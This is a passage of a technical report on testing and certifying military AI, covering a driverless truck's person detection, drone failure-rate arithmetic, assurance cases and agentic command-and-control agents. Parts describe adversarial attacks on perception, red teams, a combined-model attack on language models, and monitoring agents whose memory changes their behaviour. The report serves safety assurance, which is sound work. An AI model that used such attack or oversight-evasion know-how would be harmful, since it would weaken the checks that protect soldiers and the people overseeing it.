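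| Person in the path | Approaches | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, day | 1,400 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Standing, night | 300 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Lying down, day | 250 | 2 | 99.2% |
| Lying down, night | 50 | 8 | 84.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 12 | 99.4% |

The overall figure is above 99 per cent, but the requirement applies to each condition, and the software falls far short of it for soldiers lying down at night. If the backup radar also has trouble with people on the ground and misses half of them, the truck would fail to brake in about 8 per cent of these encounters, 80 times the limit. The assumption that the camera and the radar fail independently would then be wrong in the case where the truck relies on it.

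The program could collect more night images and retrain the model, or it could lower the speed limit at night and test the software at the shorter distances that a lower speed requires. It shouldn't give the eight failed approaches to the developers and run the same test again. The new model might learn those eight and still miss other soldiers in the dark, so the testers need fresh data.

A model that passes on recorded images still has to work in the truck. The team checks that the truck's computer is fast enough and tests the complete system in realistic scenarios, first in simulation or on a range. It can also run the software in shadow mode, where a person drives and the software's decisions are only recorded. In service, the truck has to keep checking that the team's assumptions hold, for example by measuring the light. The team also predicts the model's likely errors and designs the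 truck to tolerate them.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that takes a majority vote across several video frames because its model can't reach the required 80 per cent accuracy on every frame. If each frame had an 80 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that hides a soldier in one may hide him in all five. The truck's engineers should therefore count missed approaches, as in the table, rather than missed frames.

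AMLAS lets a reviewer trace a numerical requirement from the hazard to a test and back, to see why the requirement is 99 per cent and what depends on it. The 2021 guidance leaves some parts of the argument for others to complete, including the evidence that the test equipment resembles the fielded system.

### The Pentagon's claims-based framework

AMLAS covers one component. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues is for the whole system, including its security, legal compliance and usefulness. Its top-level claim is that the system, while it operates within its defined scope, will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. The work has three phases:

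- In the preparation phase, the developers describe the mission, the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse. They break the top-level claim into smaller ones and agree what evidence each needs and who will review it.
- To establish assurance, they assess the system, fix what they find and check the fixes, as many times as necessary. The phase ends when the reviewers accept the case for the top-level claim.
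- To maintain assurance, they monitor the system in service, control changes such as retraining, and reassess it at intervals and after major changes or incidents.

The main argument for a single case is that separate reviews leave gaps. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both are satisfied, but neither has asked whether a printed patch held up to the camera could make the robot swerve. Someone who has to connect the evidence in a single case has a reason to ask. Programs can also reuse their existing safety and security documents, which should save time.

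The framework sets no level of acceptable risk and leaves the choice of methods to the program. This makes it easy to adapt to a drone or a truck, but two programs could follow it faithfully and apply very different standards. It also counts a system as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case. Because people can be confident for bad reasons, a reviewer would do better to apply the paper's definition of assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence. The paper describes its steps only at a high level and leaves templates and examples to later work, so its promise of faster fielding is still untested.

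### Conditions that nobody can list

Some critics would reject the argument's first premise, because nobody can show that the AI works in all the conditions it will face unless they can list those conditions. The truck will go to places its designers have never seen, and Hodge and colleagues accept that a system's environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time. The Department of Defense likewise finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable.

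The program can answer that operating limits can define a boundary instead of listing every situation. "Slopes under 10 degrees, light above a set level, no snow" covers countless situations, and the truck can measure all three conditions. When it reaches a limit, it can slow down, stop or hand over to a person. This approach relies on a monitor, which is easier to check than the camera software.

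That answer works well for conditions that a sensor can measure against a threshold. It is weaker for a soldier in an unfamiliar kind of camouflage on an ordinary sunny road, where every measurement is within the limits. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases, but they have the difficulties that the traffic signs illustrated. For the rest, the certifying authority is accepting a risk that nobody has measured, and the argument for certification should list it among the risks to accept. The authority might then decide to field 20 trucks before fielding 400.

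### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Tests under ordinary conditions, however well chosen, can't predict how often the truck will fail against an enemy, because the enemy picks the conditions after seeing how the truck behaves. Suppose one pattern of netting keeps the camera software from detecting anything under it, and the pattern appears in 1 of 10,000 test images. The tests would correctly show that this flaw hardly matters in ordinary conditions. But an enemy who discovered it could put the netting on every obstacle, and the software would then miss nearly all of them.

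The program therefore needs tests that simulate deliberate attacks rather than a larger sample. Kapusta and colleagues call for red teams, who attack the system as an enemy would, and falsification searches can automate part of that work. The program's claim should also change from a failure rate to, for example, a statement that a capable team with the truck and a month to study it found no inexpensive way to make it hit someone. A successful attack would refute that claim, but how strongly a failed attack supports it depends on the team's skill and time. An independent radar brake would strengthen the claim further, because an enemy would have to deceive two different sensors. The certifying authority should still expect the claim to weaken over time as enemies capture trucks and learn from them.

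### Cases written to reach a conclusion

An assurance case starts with its conclusion, that the truck is safe. The people who write it usually work for the program, need the approval, and spend months collecting reasons to support that conclusion. Even if they are honest, they may stop looking once each claim has a supporting document. A neat diagram of the claims can then make a weak argument more persuasive than it would have been in plain prose.

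AMLAS's hidden verification data is a partial defence. The testers' task is to find realistic ways for the model to fail, and Hawkins and colleagues want testers to be more independent as the danger increases, up to working in separate teams or organisations. This is how the truck program learned about the problem with soldiers lying down at night. But the requirement already mentioned people lying down. If it hadn't, independent testers could have missed the problem, just as a safety confirmation can.

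A different kind of analysis can help here, because it starts with the harm. Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which a group that includes operators and maintainers lists the losses they care about, and then asks how each control action could lead to one. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the truck's brakes are:

- The truck doesn't brake for a soldier.
- It brakes hard when another truck is close behind.
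- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon, while someone is still in front.

Nobody in this exercise has to argue that the truck is safe, and a case about detecting people could easily omit the second and fourth answers. Mutuel says the method is not a complete solution, and it depends heavily on who takes part. An infantry soldier who has slept on the ground beside a vehicle might be the one to mention that people do this.

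The certifying authority can also pay someone outside the program to write the best case for refusing to certify the truck, using the same evidence. If the two documents differ on a premise, the authority knows where to ask for another test. Going back to checklists wouldn't solve the problem of bias, because a program can fill in a checklist just as optimistically and record even less of its reasoning for others to challenge.

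## The two arguments worked through with numbers

This example uses a small drone rather than the truck because US test ranges apply published numerical limits to the risk from flights. The hypothetical drone avoids obstacles with learned software, carries a separate flight termination system and is about to make a one-hour test flight. All figures for the drone are illustrative, and a real program would have to justify each one.

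### The test flight

The risk of the flight is the product of three numbers:

expected casualties = chance that the AI fails × chance that termination then fails × expected casualties if both fail

A safety release can assume the worst about the AI, so the probability that the software sends the drone somewhere dangerous during the hour is set to 1. Suppose that termination fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the resulting crash injures anyone within an area of 20 square metres. If 500 people live in each square kilometre below, that gives 0.01 expected casualties per crash. The product is 1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 expected casualties per flight, or one expected casualty per 100,000 flights.

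One failure in 1,000 is a realistic figure for termination. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires safety systems for rocket launches to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers usually predict this from component data. Showing it by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful activations in a row, which is feasible for a radio receiver and a relay on a test bench.

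The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) limits the risk to the public to 0.0001 expected casualties per mission. The drone's figure is a tenth of that. It is also below a third of the limit, the level under which the standard lets a range skip the analysis of uncertainty. Two other limits in the standard could still matter:

- No member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty in a single mission. If the only people nearby were a family of four in a farmhouse, each would face 2.5 in a million.
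- The public's total risk should stay below 0.003 expected casualties a year, if the range measures annual risk. The drone would reach that after 300 flights.

However, this standard covers rockets, missiles and artillery, and explicitly leaves drones to another document. The Range Commanders Council's drone standard requires fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours, or 0.000001 for this flight, and the drone is ten times over that limit.

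The program could fly the drone where fewer than 50 people live per square kilometre, or keep it over unoccupied ground, which meets the standard without a casualty estimate.

The formula also assumes that a successful termination hurts nobody. Since the AI certainly fails, the drone will come down on almost every flight. If each successful termination caused 0.0001 expected casualties, the total risk would be 11 times higher. The 2023 standard treats this as a conditional risk and tells ranges to check that their termination rules don't create an unacceptable danger.

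### A cause that disables both

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the causes of AI failure don't also make termination more likely to fail. Suppose that in 2 per cent of the AI's failures, radio interference both throws off the drone's navigation and blocks the termination command. Termination then fails in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 of the AI's failures, or about 2.1 per cent. Expected casualties rise to about 0.00021 per flight, 21 times the earlier figure. That is about twice the limit for rockets and 210 times the limit for drones.

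Better termination hardware would hardly help. If it failed independently only once in a million demands, the total would still be 0.0002, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the interference. Even with perfect hardware, the system would meet the drone limit only if the shared cause affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 AI failures.

The 2 per cent is also hard to measure. To show by testing that a shared cause affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 AI failures, the team would need to see termination work in about 3,000 AI failures. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA similarly argued that experiments could not establish that separately written versions of the same software failed independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

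Evidence of independence must therefore come mostly from the design. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires that no failure elsewhere in the vehicle can prevent termination. The termination system must have a separate main power supply, and the system may share a component only if range safety staff approve and the program shows that sharing it won't reduce reliability. The drone standard also calls for programs to identify common-mode failures and assess their probability.

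### The failure rate that deployment requires

Once the drone is in service, nobody clears the ground below it. Suppose it has no termination system and flies over towns with 2,500 people per square kilometre, where each hazardous failure causes 0.05 expected casualties. The certifying authority will accept at most one casualty per million flight hours, so the drone may have at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 hazardous failures per hour, or one every 50,000 hours.

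The release simply assumed that the AI would fail. Certification needs an estimate of how often it fails, and the obvious source is a record of flights. If hazardous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). The upper 95 per cent limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ T, or about 3 ÷ T

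Thirty hours without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per hour, a limit 5,000 times the rate the authority can accept. A fleet that failed once every ten hours on average would cause 5,000 casualties per million flight hours, but would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing the 30 hours without a failure.

To reach 0.00002 per hour, the program needs 3 ÷ 0.00002, or 150,000 clean hours. One drone flying day and night would take 17 years. If failures occur during the test, the program needs more:

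| Hazardous failures during the test | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 315,000 |
| 3 | 388,000 |

The second row comes from e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 4.74.

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the 95 per cent measures how hard the test would be for an unreliable system to pass, not the probability that the drone is safe. A drone that only just met the target would have a 5 per cent chance of flying 150,000 hours without a failure, and even one ten times better would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. A program manager who budgets for exactly 150,000 hours will probably need more.

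Butler and Finelli used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about very high dependability the same year. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the point to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse.

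### What the formula takes for granted

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) offer a way to justify the calculation despite MIL-STD-882E's warning that engineers can't estimate software reliability as they would hardware reliability. They accept that software in the same state gives the same output for the same input, but argue that engineers can estimate how often, in use, it will receive an input that it gets wrong. The drone's failure rate therefore describes the software and its surroundings together. The formula is valid only under four assumptions about them.

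A constant rate means that the last hour of the test is as dangerous as the first, and so is an hour in service three years later. But conditions change as new power lines go up, the camera lens gets scratched, and other aircraft become more common.

The hours must also be independent. If the drone flies the same route every day, the software receives nearly the same images and will probably respond in nearly the same way, so a hundred such flights may provide little more evidence than one. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose a drone that fails in one hour has a 90 per cent chance of failing in the next, because the weather and the route are the same. Its failures then come in clusters averaging ten hours. The program would probably see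 a tenth as many clusters as it would independent failures, so it would need about 1.5 million failure-free hours to support the same claim.

The system must stay unchanged throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. Fifty drones flying eight hours a day would reach 150,000 hours in just over a year. If the developer retrained the model every month, each version would have only about 12,000 hours, enough to show a rate below 0.00025 per hour, which is more than 12 times the target.

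The fourth assumption is that the test hours resemble real use. Suppose the drone fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour over open country and 0.0005 over towns. If 2 per cent of the test hours are over towns, the average is just under 0.00002 and the drone appears to meet the target. In a unit that flies it over towns half the time, the same drone with the same software would fail at a rate of about 0.00026 per hour, about 13 times the target. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models.

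Real use may also go beyond anything the test covered. Kläs and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a learned component always fails outside its intended scope. The limit on its failure rate is then:

total failure rate ≤ rate inside the scope × (1 − share of use outside it) + share of use outside it

Their example is software that recognises stop signs on German roads and is allowed to miss at most 0.2 per cent of them. If 0.05 per cent of its use is outside that scope, for example because the car has crossed into France, it is allowed to miss only about 0.15 per cent of the signs within scope.

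The drone has a much stricter target, so small excursions matter more. If one flight hour in 10,000 is outside its operating limits and each such hour counts as a hazardous failure, those hours alone contribute 0.0001 failures per hour. That is five times the total allowance, and no amount of testing inside the limits could make up for it. At one hour in 100,000, they would still use half the allowance and double the clean hours needed, to 300,000. This is a deliberate worst case, since the drone won't fail every time it leaves its limits, but assuming a lower failure rate there would require evidence about conditions the program didn't plan to test.

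The 30 hours also have to be clean because the AI flew well, and not because a safety pilot took over.

### Starting from prior evidence

A program usually has some evidence before it begins, which may come from design reviews, simulations and flights of similar earlier drones. Bayesian inference, which updates an earlier belief in the light of new data, can combine this evidence with the flight record. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the result depends so heavily on the choice of prior that an unsupported one could make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

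In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers state only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as being 80 per cent confident that the rate is below some figure. The method then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this statement.

Suppose the drone's engineers have a confidence θ that its failure rate is no more than ε = 0.000002 per hour, ten times better than the target p = 0.00002. For a clean record, the least favourable distribution puts all of that confidence at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After T clean hours, the probability that the drone meets the target is at least:

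θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

The hours needed to raise this to 95 per cent depend heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is ten times better than the target | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 164,000 |
| 80% | 87,000 |
| 90% | 42,000 |
| 94% | 11,000 |

The method can reduce the required hours to a feasible number, but only if engineers start out nearly as confident as they need to be at the end. With a prior of 94 per cent, nearly all the assurance comes from the evidence behind that prior, so a reviewer should spend most of their time examining it. For learned software, this evidence is often weak. A good record with an earlier drone is weaker evidence about a new one if the new drone's model was trained on different images.

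A failure during the test also adds far more hours than it does under the simple formula. The least favourable distribution could now place the engineers' confidence on a failure rate of zero, which a single failure would rule out, so they must also state the lowest rate they find believable. If they choose one failure in 10 million hours and begin with 80 per cent confidence, one failure raises the required testing from 87,000 hours to about 345,000. Older versions of the method were for equipment such as nuclear protection systems and assumed a test without failures. The 2019 paper extended the method to tests with failures because AI systems do fail in operation.

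*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that ties the method to staged deployment. The program initially claims only that the system will probably run without failure for a limited period, rather than trying to prove a lifetime rate at the outset. It keeps exposure small at first, and each safe period supports a longer claim. This is easier to achieve, but people in the early stages still bear a risk that the program hasn't yet measured. The paper also cites work showing that road testing sometimes can't demonstrate the desired reliability at all.

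### Simulating the rare cases

Most flight hours are uneventful, and a simulator can skip them. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correct for this by weighting each failure in proportion to p(x) ÷ q(x), where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in real use and q(x) is how often the simulator produces it.

Suppose the drone meets a thin wire at dusk once in 10,000 flight hours. The team simulates 3,000 of these encounters, and the drone hits the wire in 300. The estimated rate of these collisions in ordinary flying is (300 ÷ 3,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000), or 0.00001 per hour. This is about one collision every 100,000 hours, half the allowance.

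Unlike a falsification search, importance sampling can estimate how often a collision would happen, provided that the real frequencies are known. If wires at dusk are actually ten times as common as assumed, the rate is 0.0001 and the drone is far over its limit, even though the simulated flights would be the same. The simulated camera must also capture the wire as the real one does. The simulator must include every situation that could cause a failure, because a dangerous situation that has no chance of appearing adds nothing to the estimate.

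### Narrower claims, and a safeguard in service

The target limits casualties, so the permitted failure rate depends on how many people are below. Over farmland with 25 people per square kilometre, the same crash causes 0.0005 expected casualties instead of 0.05. The drone may then fail once in 500 hours, which takes only 1,500 flight hours without a failure to show. The authority could approve it for farmland first and leave the decision on towns until later.

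Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend a similar approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate. The program trains the system in all its skills but at first allows it to use only the least risky ones, under supervision, as a hospital does with junior doctors. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the other skills.

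Splitting a claim helps only if some of the conditions are less dangerous or already have good evidence. If the drone had to meet the rate of 0.00002 separately in ten kinds of weather, it would need 150,000 clean hours in each. The farmland approval also assumes that the drone stays over farmland, so it needs a boundary that the AI can't override. The 1,500 hours would provide little evidence about how safely it flies over towns.

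Keeping an independent safeguard in service can reduce the burden even more. Suppose a separate monitor takes control when the drone gets too close to an obstacle, and that it fails once in 1,000 demands. Over towns, the AI may then fail 1,000 times as often as before, or once in 50 hours, which the program can show with 150 hours without a failure. The program would also need about 3,000 successful interventions to support the monitor's assumed failure rate, but it can stage those with dummy obstacles on an empty range.

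The 150 hours depend on the same assumption as the test flight. If 2 per cent of the AI's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because fog blinds both sets of sensors, the requirement rises to about 3,100 hours. Shared causes are harder to rule out in service, where the drone will meet weather, dirt and interference that were absent from the range. The staged interventions must include those conditions, or the figure of one failure in 1,000 applies only to the range.

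## When evidence from one version or setting supports another

A program that needs thousands of clean hours has reason to count those it has already completed, some of which may come from tests under a safety release or from an earlier version of the software. Richard and colleagues point out that every test fixes four things: the test article, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures. Whether the earlier hours count depends on these four things, and a reviewer can check them both when a system moves from the range into service and when one version replaces another.

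| | From the range into service | From version 5.0 to version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test article | Did the tested truck have the certified software and the same hardware? | What did the update alter, directly or through retraining? |
| Conditions | Did the range have the weather, ground and people that units will meet? | Will units take the new version to places where they didn't use the old one? |
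| Sampled cases | Did the cases represent real use, or only what the release allowed? | Do the old cases include situations that the new version might handle worse? |
| Measures | Did the team record what the AI did, or only whether anyone got hurt? | Does the old pass mark still fit, for example if the truck is now faster? |

When the version or setting tested differs from the one under review, the test evidence is ruled out only for claims that the difference affects. If version 5.1 changes the camera model and nothing else, the brake tests on version 5.0 still count, because the truck weighs the same and the same software applies the brakes. The detection tests don't count, because they measured the old model's performance. The program therefore has to go through its results one by one, since a reviewer can't tell from a file entry reading "range testing complete" which results still apply.

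A test under a safety release also supports claims about some conditions and not others. If the truck approached a standing dummy 40 times at 15 km/h in dry daylight, and the team recorded the distance at which the camera software detected the dummy each time, those results can support a claim about detecting standing people in dry daylight, but not one about night driving.

Failures on the range usually predict performance in service better than successes do. A truck that misses a standing dummy in good light on an empty course will probably miss people on a crowded road at dusk. A new version may have fixed the fault, but the program should repeat the failed case before claiming that it has.

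### Interventions hide failures

Safeguards on the range stop many failures before they are complete, so the team has to replay each intervention and work out what the AI would have done without it.

Suppose the truck makes 200 approaches to dummies while an engineer holds the cut-off, and it never hits one. The formula used for the drone's flight hours would put the collision rate below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the engineer stopped the truck 30 times, and the team replays all 30 stops.

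| Outcome | Approaches |
|---|---|
| The AI stopped the truck without help | 170 |
| The engineer stopped it, but the AI would have stopped in time | 18 |
| The engineer stopped it, and it would otherwise have hit the dummy | 9 |
| The engineer stopped it, and the replay is inconclusive | 3 |
| Actual collisions | 0 |

The AI would therefore have hit between 9 and 12 dummies in 200 approaches, or 4.5 to 6 per cent. With 12 hits, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 10 per cent. Excluding the 30 approaches with interventions would be no better, because it would remove the hardest cases, and the remaining 170 would suggest a rate below 1.8 per cent.

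A replay needs a recording of the sensor data, the AI's commands and the time of each intervention. At 15 km/h on dry ground, the truck needs about 5 metres to stop. If the engineer intervenes when the dummy is 10 metres away, the truck stops about 5 metres from it, so the recorded images cover the approach down to that distance. The team can run the camera software on these images. The truck would have stopped in time if the software reports the dummy at 7 metres, but would have hit it if the software has reported nothing by 5 metres.

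If an engineer intervenes at 20 metres, the camera records no images from closer than about 15. The team then has to simulate the rest of the approach, and the reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Even the recorded images make the software's task slightly too easy, because the camera captures more frames per metre when the truck is braking.

When nobody is nearby and the targets are foam dummies, the engineer can leave the cut-off alone and let the truck hit them. This uses up a few dummies but removes most of the guesswork.

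The count should also include automatic interventions. If a separate radar brake stopped the truck in 5 of the 170 approaches, the AI didn't stop it in those cases. An outsider can't work out how often the AI pilots would have failed in the X-62A's dogfights, for example, without the number of automatic safety trips. The team should also replay some of the runs in which nothing happened, because the software may have overlooked a dummy beside the course, where the mistake had no effect.

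### Experiments and confirmation tests

The Department of Defense includes experimentation among its methods for testing autonomous systems. In an experiment, testers look for unexpected behaviour. They may change the software between runs, try odd conditions and follow up interesting results. Early tests under a safety release are a good time for this, because the safeguards prevent harm if the AI misbehaves. A confirmation test, by contrast, checks a stated requirement, so the team must choose the software version, the cases and the pass mark before testing starts.

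Experiments can make the AI look worse than it is. If testers discover that the camera software works poorly in low sun and spend an afternoon driving into it, the truck might fail to detect 30 dummies in 100 approaches. If, in service, low sun affects only one approach in 50 and the software makes no other mistakes, it will fail to detect 0.6 per cent of people.

Choosing the best-scoring of many versions can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the camera software, each of which misses 5 per cent of people, and tests each version on 50 approaches. A single version has about an 8 per cent chance of missing nobody. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 80 per cent. The team would choose that version, but its score would be luck, and it would probably miss someone in a fresh set of 50 approaches.

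Experiments therefore help certification mainly by improving the confirmation test. Once testers know about low sun, the program can write a requirement for it and make sure the later test includes enough approaches into the sun.

### Surrogate aircraft

A surrogate is a vehicle that carries the AI when the intended vehicle is not yet ready or is too valuable to risk. The X-62A can serve as a surrogate for other aircraft, as can a cheap drone that the team is willing to crash.

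With a surrogate, engineers can see how the AI handles real delays, radio faults and weather, and they can practise taking control from it. But the certificate will name a different test article, which may have its sensors elsewhere and respond to commands at a different speed. Suppose a surrogate drone flying at 50 metres per second takes one second to bank into a turn, and the fielded drone takes 1.6 seconds. At the same speed, the fielded drone travels 30 metres further before it turns, so it would hit an obstacle that the surrogate cleared by 20 metres. The team should repeat some of the manoeuvres on the fielded drone and compare the two before counting the surrogate's results as evidence.

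### Checking a simulation against live runs

Simulation can supply thousands of cases that no range could stage, but the team first has to show that it predicts what happens in live runs. One way to do this is:

1. The team states what it will use the simulation for, and how large an error would change the decision.
2. It records live runs and sets some of them aside.
3. It adjusts the simulation until it reproduces the remaining runs.
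4. It simulates the runs that it set aside, without adjusting anything further, and compares the results.
5. It writes down the conditions that the comparison covered, and does not rely on the simulation outside them.

The comparison has to include the worst results as well as the average. Suppose the team sets aside 40 live approaches, and the camera software detects a person at an average of 40 metres in the live runs and 41 metres in the simulated ones. In three of the live runs, however, it detects the person at less than 28 metres, which is too late to stop from 30 km/h on wet grass. None of the simulated runs has a detection that late. The simulation is useful for studying ordinary approaches, but it can't support a claim about how often the truck fails to stop.

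Few live runs also make the check weak, because even if all 40 pairs agreed, the simulation could still be wrong in about 7 per cent of cases. The check applies to only one model, so the team should repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining. A retrained model may rely on an image detail, such as cloth texture, that the old model ignored and the simulator draws badly.

### Agentic systems in command and control

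So far the truck has changed only when someone installed new software or took it somewhere new. In an August 2026 paper on agentic AI in command and control (directing military forces), Richard and colleagues studied systems that can change without either. Two months earlier, the Department of War had launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing.

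The researchers examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, to identify what each practice assumes about the system. They found eight assumptions and concluded that all eight hold less well for agentic systems. They then derived ten narrower claims that a program might still be able to support.

| Subject | What testers usually assume | Narrower claims |
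|---|---|---|
| Describing the system in advance | Behaviour falls into known classes; testers know the inputs; the set of tools and connections is fixed | The agent has one limited role; testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks good; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable; evidence lasts until a declared change; the objective stays the same | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge it; corrections reach everything that relied on the error in time |
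| Combining parts | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Testers have fresh evidence for the whole; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace failures to their source; they can detect new capabilities or goals |
| Supervision | An operator can keep the system under control | None derived |

One of the paper's scenarios shows how test evidence can become invalid without a new software version. An agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval group and carries it over from one watch to the next. The incoming officer inherits the agent's earlier guesses along with its observations and can't tell them apart. The stored guesses, which weren't there during testing, also affect what the agent does next. The configuration record still lists the certified software, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the evidence valid but remove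 the feature the navy wanted.

In an experiment that the paper cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two language models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. The attacker chose that combination, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a military system, but they do show that good test results for each part can't replace a test of the combination.

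A narrower claim is easier to check. Showing that a planning agent gives sound advice would require judging every plan it might produce. A program could instead claim that separate software stops the agent from reassigning the unit protecting the main force without an officer's approval. Testers can attack that software directly, though this wouldn't show whether the rest of the plan is any good.

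Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field such a system becomes "a continuing act". The authority approves a limited role, makes someone responsible for each remaining uncertainty, and sets the conditions under which the evidence expires. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, including its original memory, and regularly give it a sample of the inputs the fielded agent receives. If their responses differ by more than the ordinary variation, what the fielded agent has stored has probably changed its behaviour. The difference doesn't show which response is better, since an agent that has learned that a bridge is down should plan differently.

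A program could abuse this idea by fielding an agent on little evidence and promising to collect the rest later, while soldiers bear the risk. The approach is reasonable only if the existing evidence supports the first approval and someone has the authority to withdraw the agent and a way to tell when that is necessary.

The paper has other limits. The researchers read only public documents, so classified or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no tests themselves. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has tried those remedies in command and control. They chose their dozen interviewees from their own contacts. They also left out conventional machine learning, so the findings apply only in part to the truck's camera software.

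The most important omission is human supervision. The researchers argue that agentic systems make it harder for an operator to understand what is happening and intervene in time, but they didn't assess what evidence could restore confidence in the operator. That would take studies of operators at work and a stable measure of the agent's behaviour to compare with their trust in it. Armed forces often promise human oversight of these systems, but none of the ten claims would establish that this oversight works.

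### Which changes need a new safety finding

Change control is the process by which a program decides whether to make a change and what evidence it needs afterwards. A software change needs a new safety finding if it could make a mishap more likely or more severe, weaken a safeguard, or extend the operating limits. For the truck, the results might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that still counts | What needs fresh evidence |
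|---|---|---|
| New colours on an operator's screen that is isolated from the driving software | Nearly all | Whether operators still notice warnings |
| New radio software | Detection and braking | Cut-off delay and behaviour when the signal is lost |
| Retrained camera model | Brakes, speed governor and cut-off | Detection in every condition, and how often the camera and radar fail together |
| Higher speed limit | Detection at distances already tested | Stopping distance, and detection further away |
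| Same software, first use in snow | Results for other conditions | Everything that depends on visibility or grip |

Moving the system into snow involves no software change, so a review triggered only by new code would miss it. Even changing a warning from red to orange may affect whether a tired soldier reacts. The engineers who made a change shouldn't be the only people to decide that it doesn't matter.

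When a model has a safety role, the program should presume that retraining it requires a new finding. That finding may be small if the safeguards are unchanged and the new model performs well.

### Regression testing after retraining

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. After retraining, the team needs to compare the two versions case by case, because the overall score can improve even if the new version fails cases that the old one passed.

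Suppose version 5.0 misses 10 people in 2,000 recorded approaches and version 5.1 misses 8. The new version detects 9 of the 10 people that the old one missed, but it misses 7 that the old one detected, all of them soldiers carrying stretchers. If 100 of the recorded approaches are by stretcher-bearers, the new version misses 7 per cent of them, against a limit of 1 per cent. The team should reject it even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

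The old cases show what has become worse, but the program still needs fresh ones to estimate the new version's overall failure rate.

Agentic systems also need repeated runs, since they may respond differently to the same input. If the old version of a planning agent succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and the new one succeeds in 7 of 10, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a drop from 90 to 70 successes in 100 runs would almost certainly be real.

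### Expiry conditions and monitoring in service

Each important result should have a condition that ends its validity and a person responsible for watching for that condition. The truck's brake results might expire if its weight rises by more than 5 per cent, and its detection results might expire if a unit moves to a kind of terrain that the tests didn't cover. Either might also expire after an accident judged very unlikely in the safety case.

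The program can detect some of these conditions by monitoring how often the radar brake acts, because each time it does, the camera software may have missed a person. Suppose the brake acted twice per 1,000 kilometres during testing, and the fleet drives 5,000 kilometres a month. The program would expect about 10 interventions a month. If nothing had changed, 18 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 70, so 18 would be a sensible threshold for investigating. The cause might be a dirty lens, or the trucks might now be working in busier camps.

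A program that updates the expected figure every month should also compare each month with the original test results. Richard and colleagues warn that a baseline which keeps adjusting can hide a slow decline. If the intervention rate rose by 10 per cent a month, no single month would look unusual compared with the one before, but the rate would more than double in eight months.

Monitoring can't detect everything. If the camera and the radar both miss a person who happens to step out of the way, neither records anything. Recertifying on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two or three years, gives people a reason to check assumptions that no sensor measures, such as whether soldiers still use the truck as its designers expected. If an expiry condition occurs earlier, recertification should not wait for the scheduled date.

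### Approving future changes in advance

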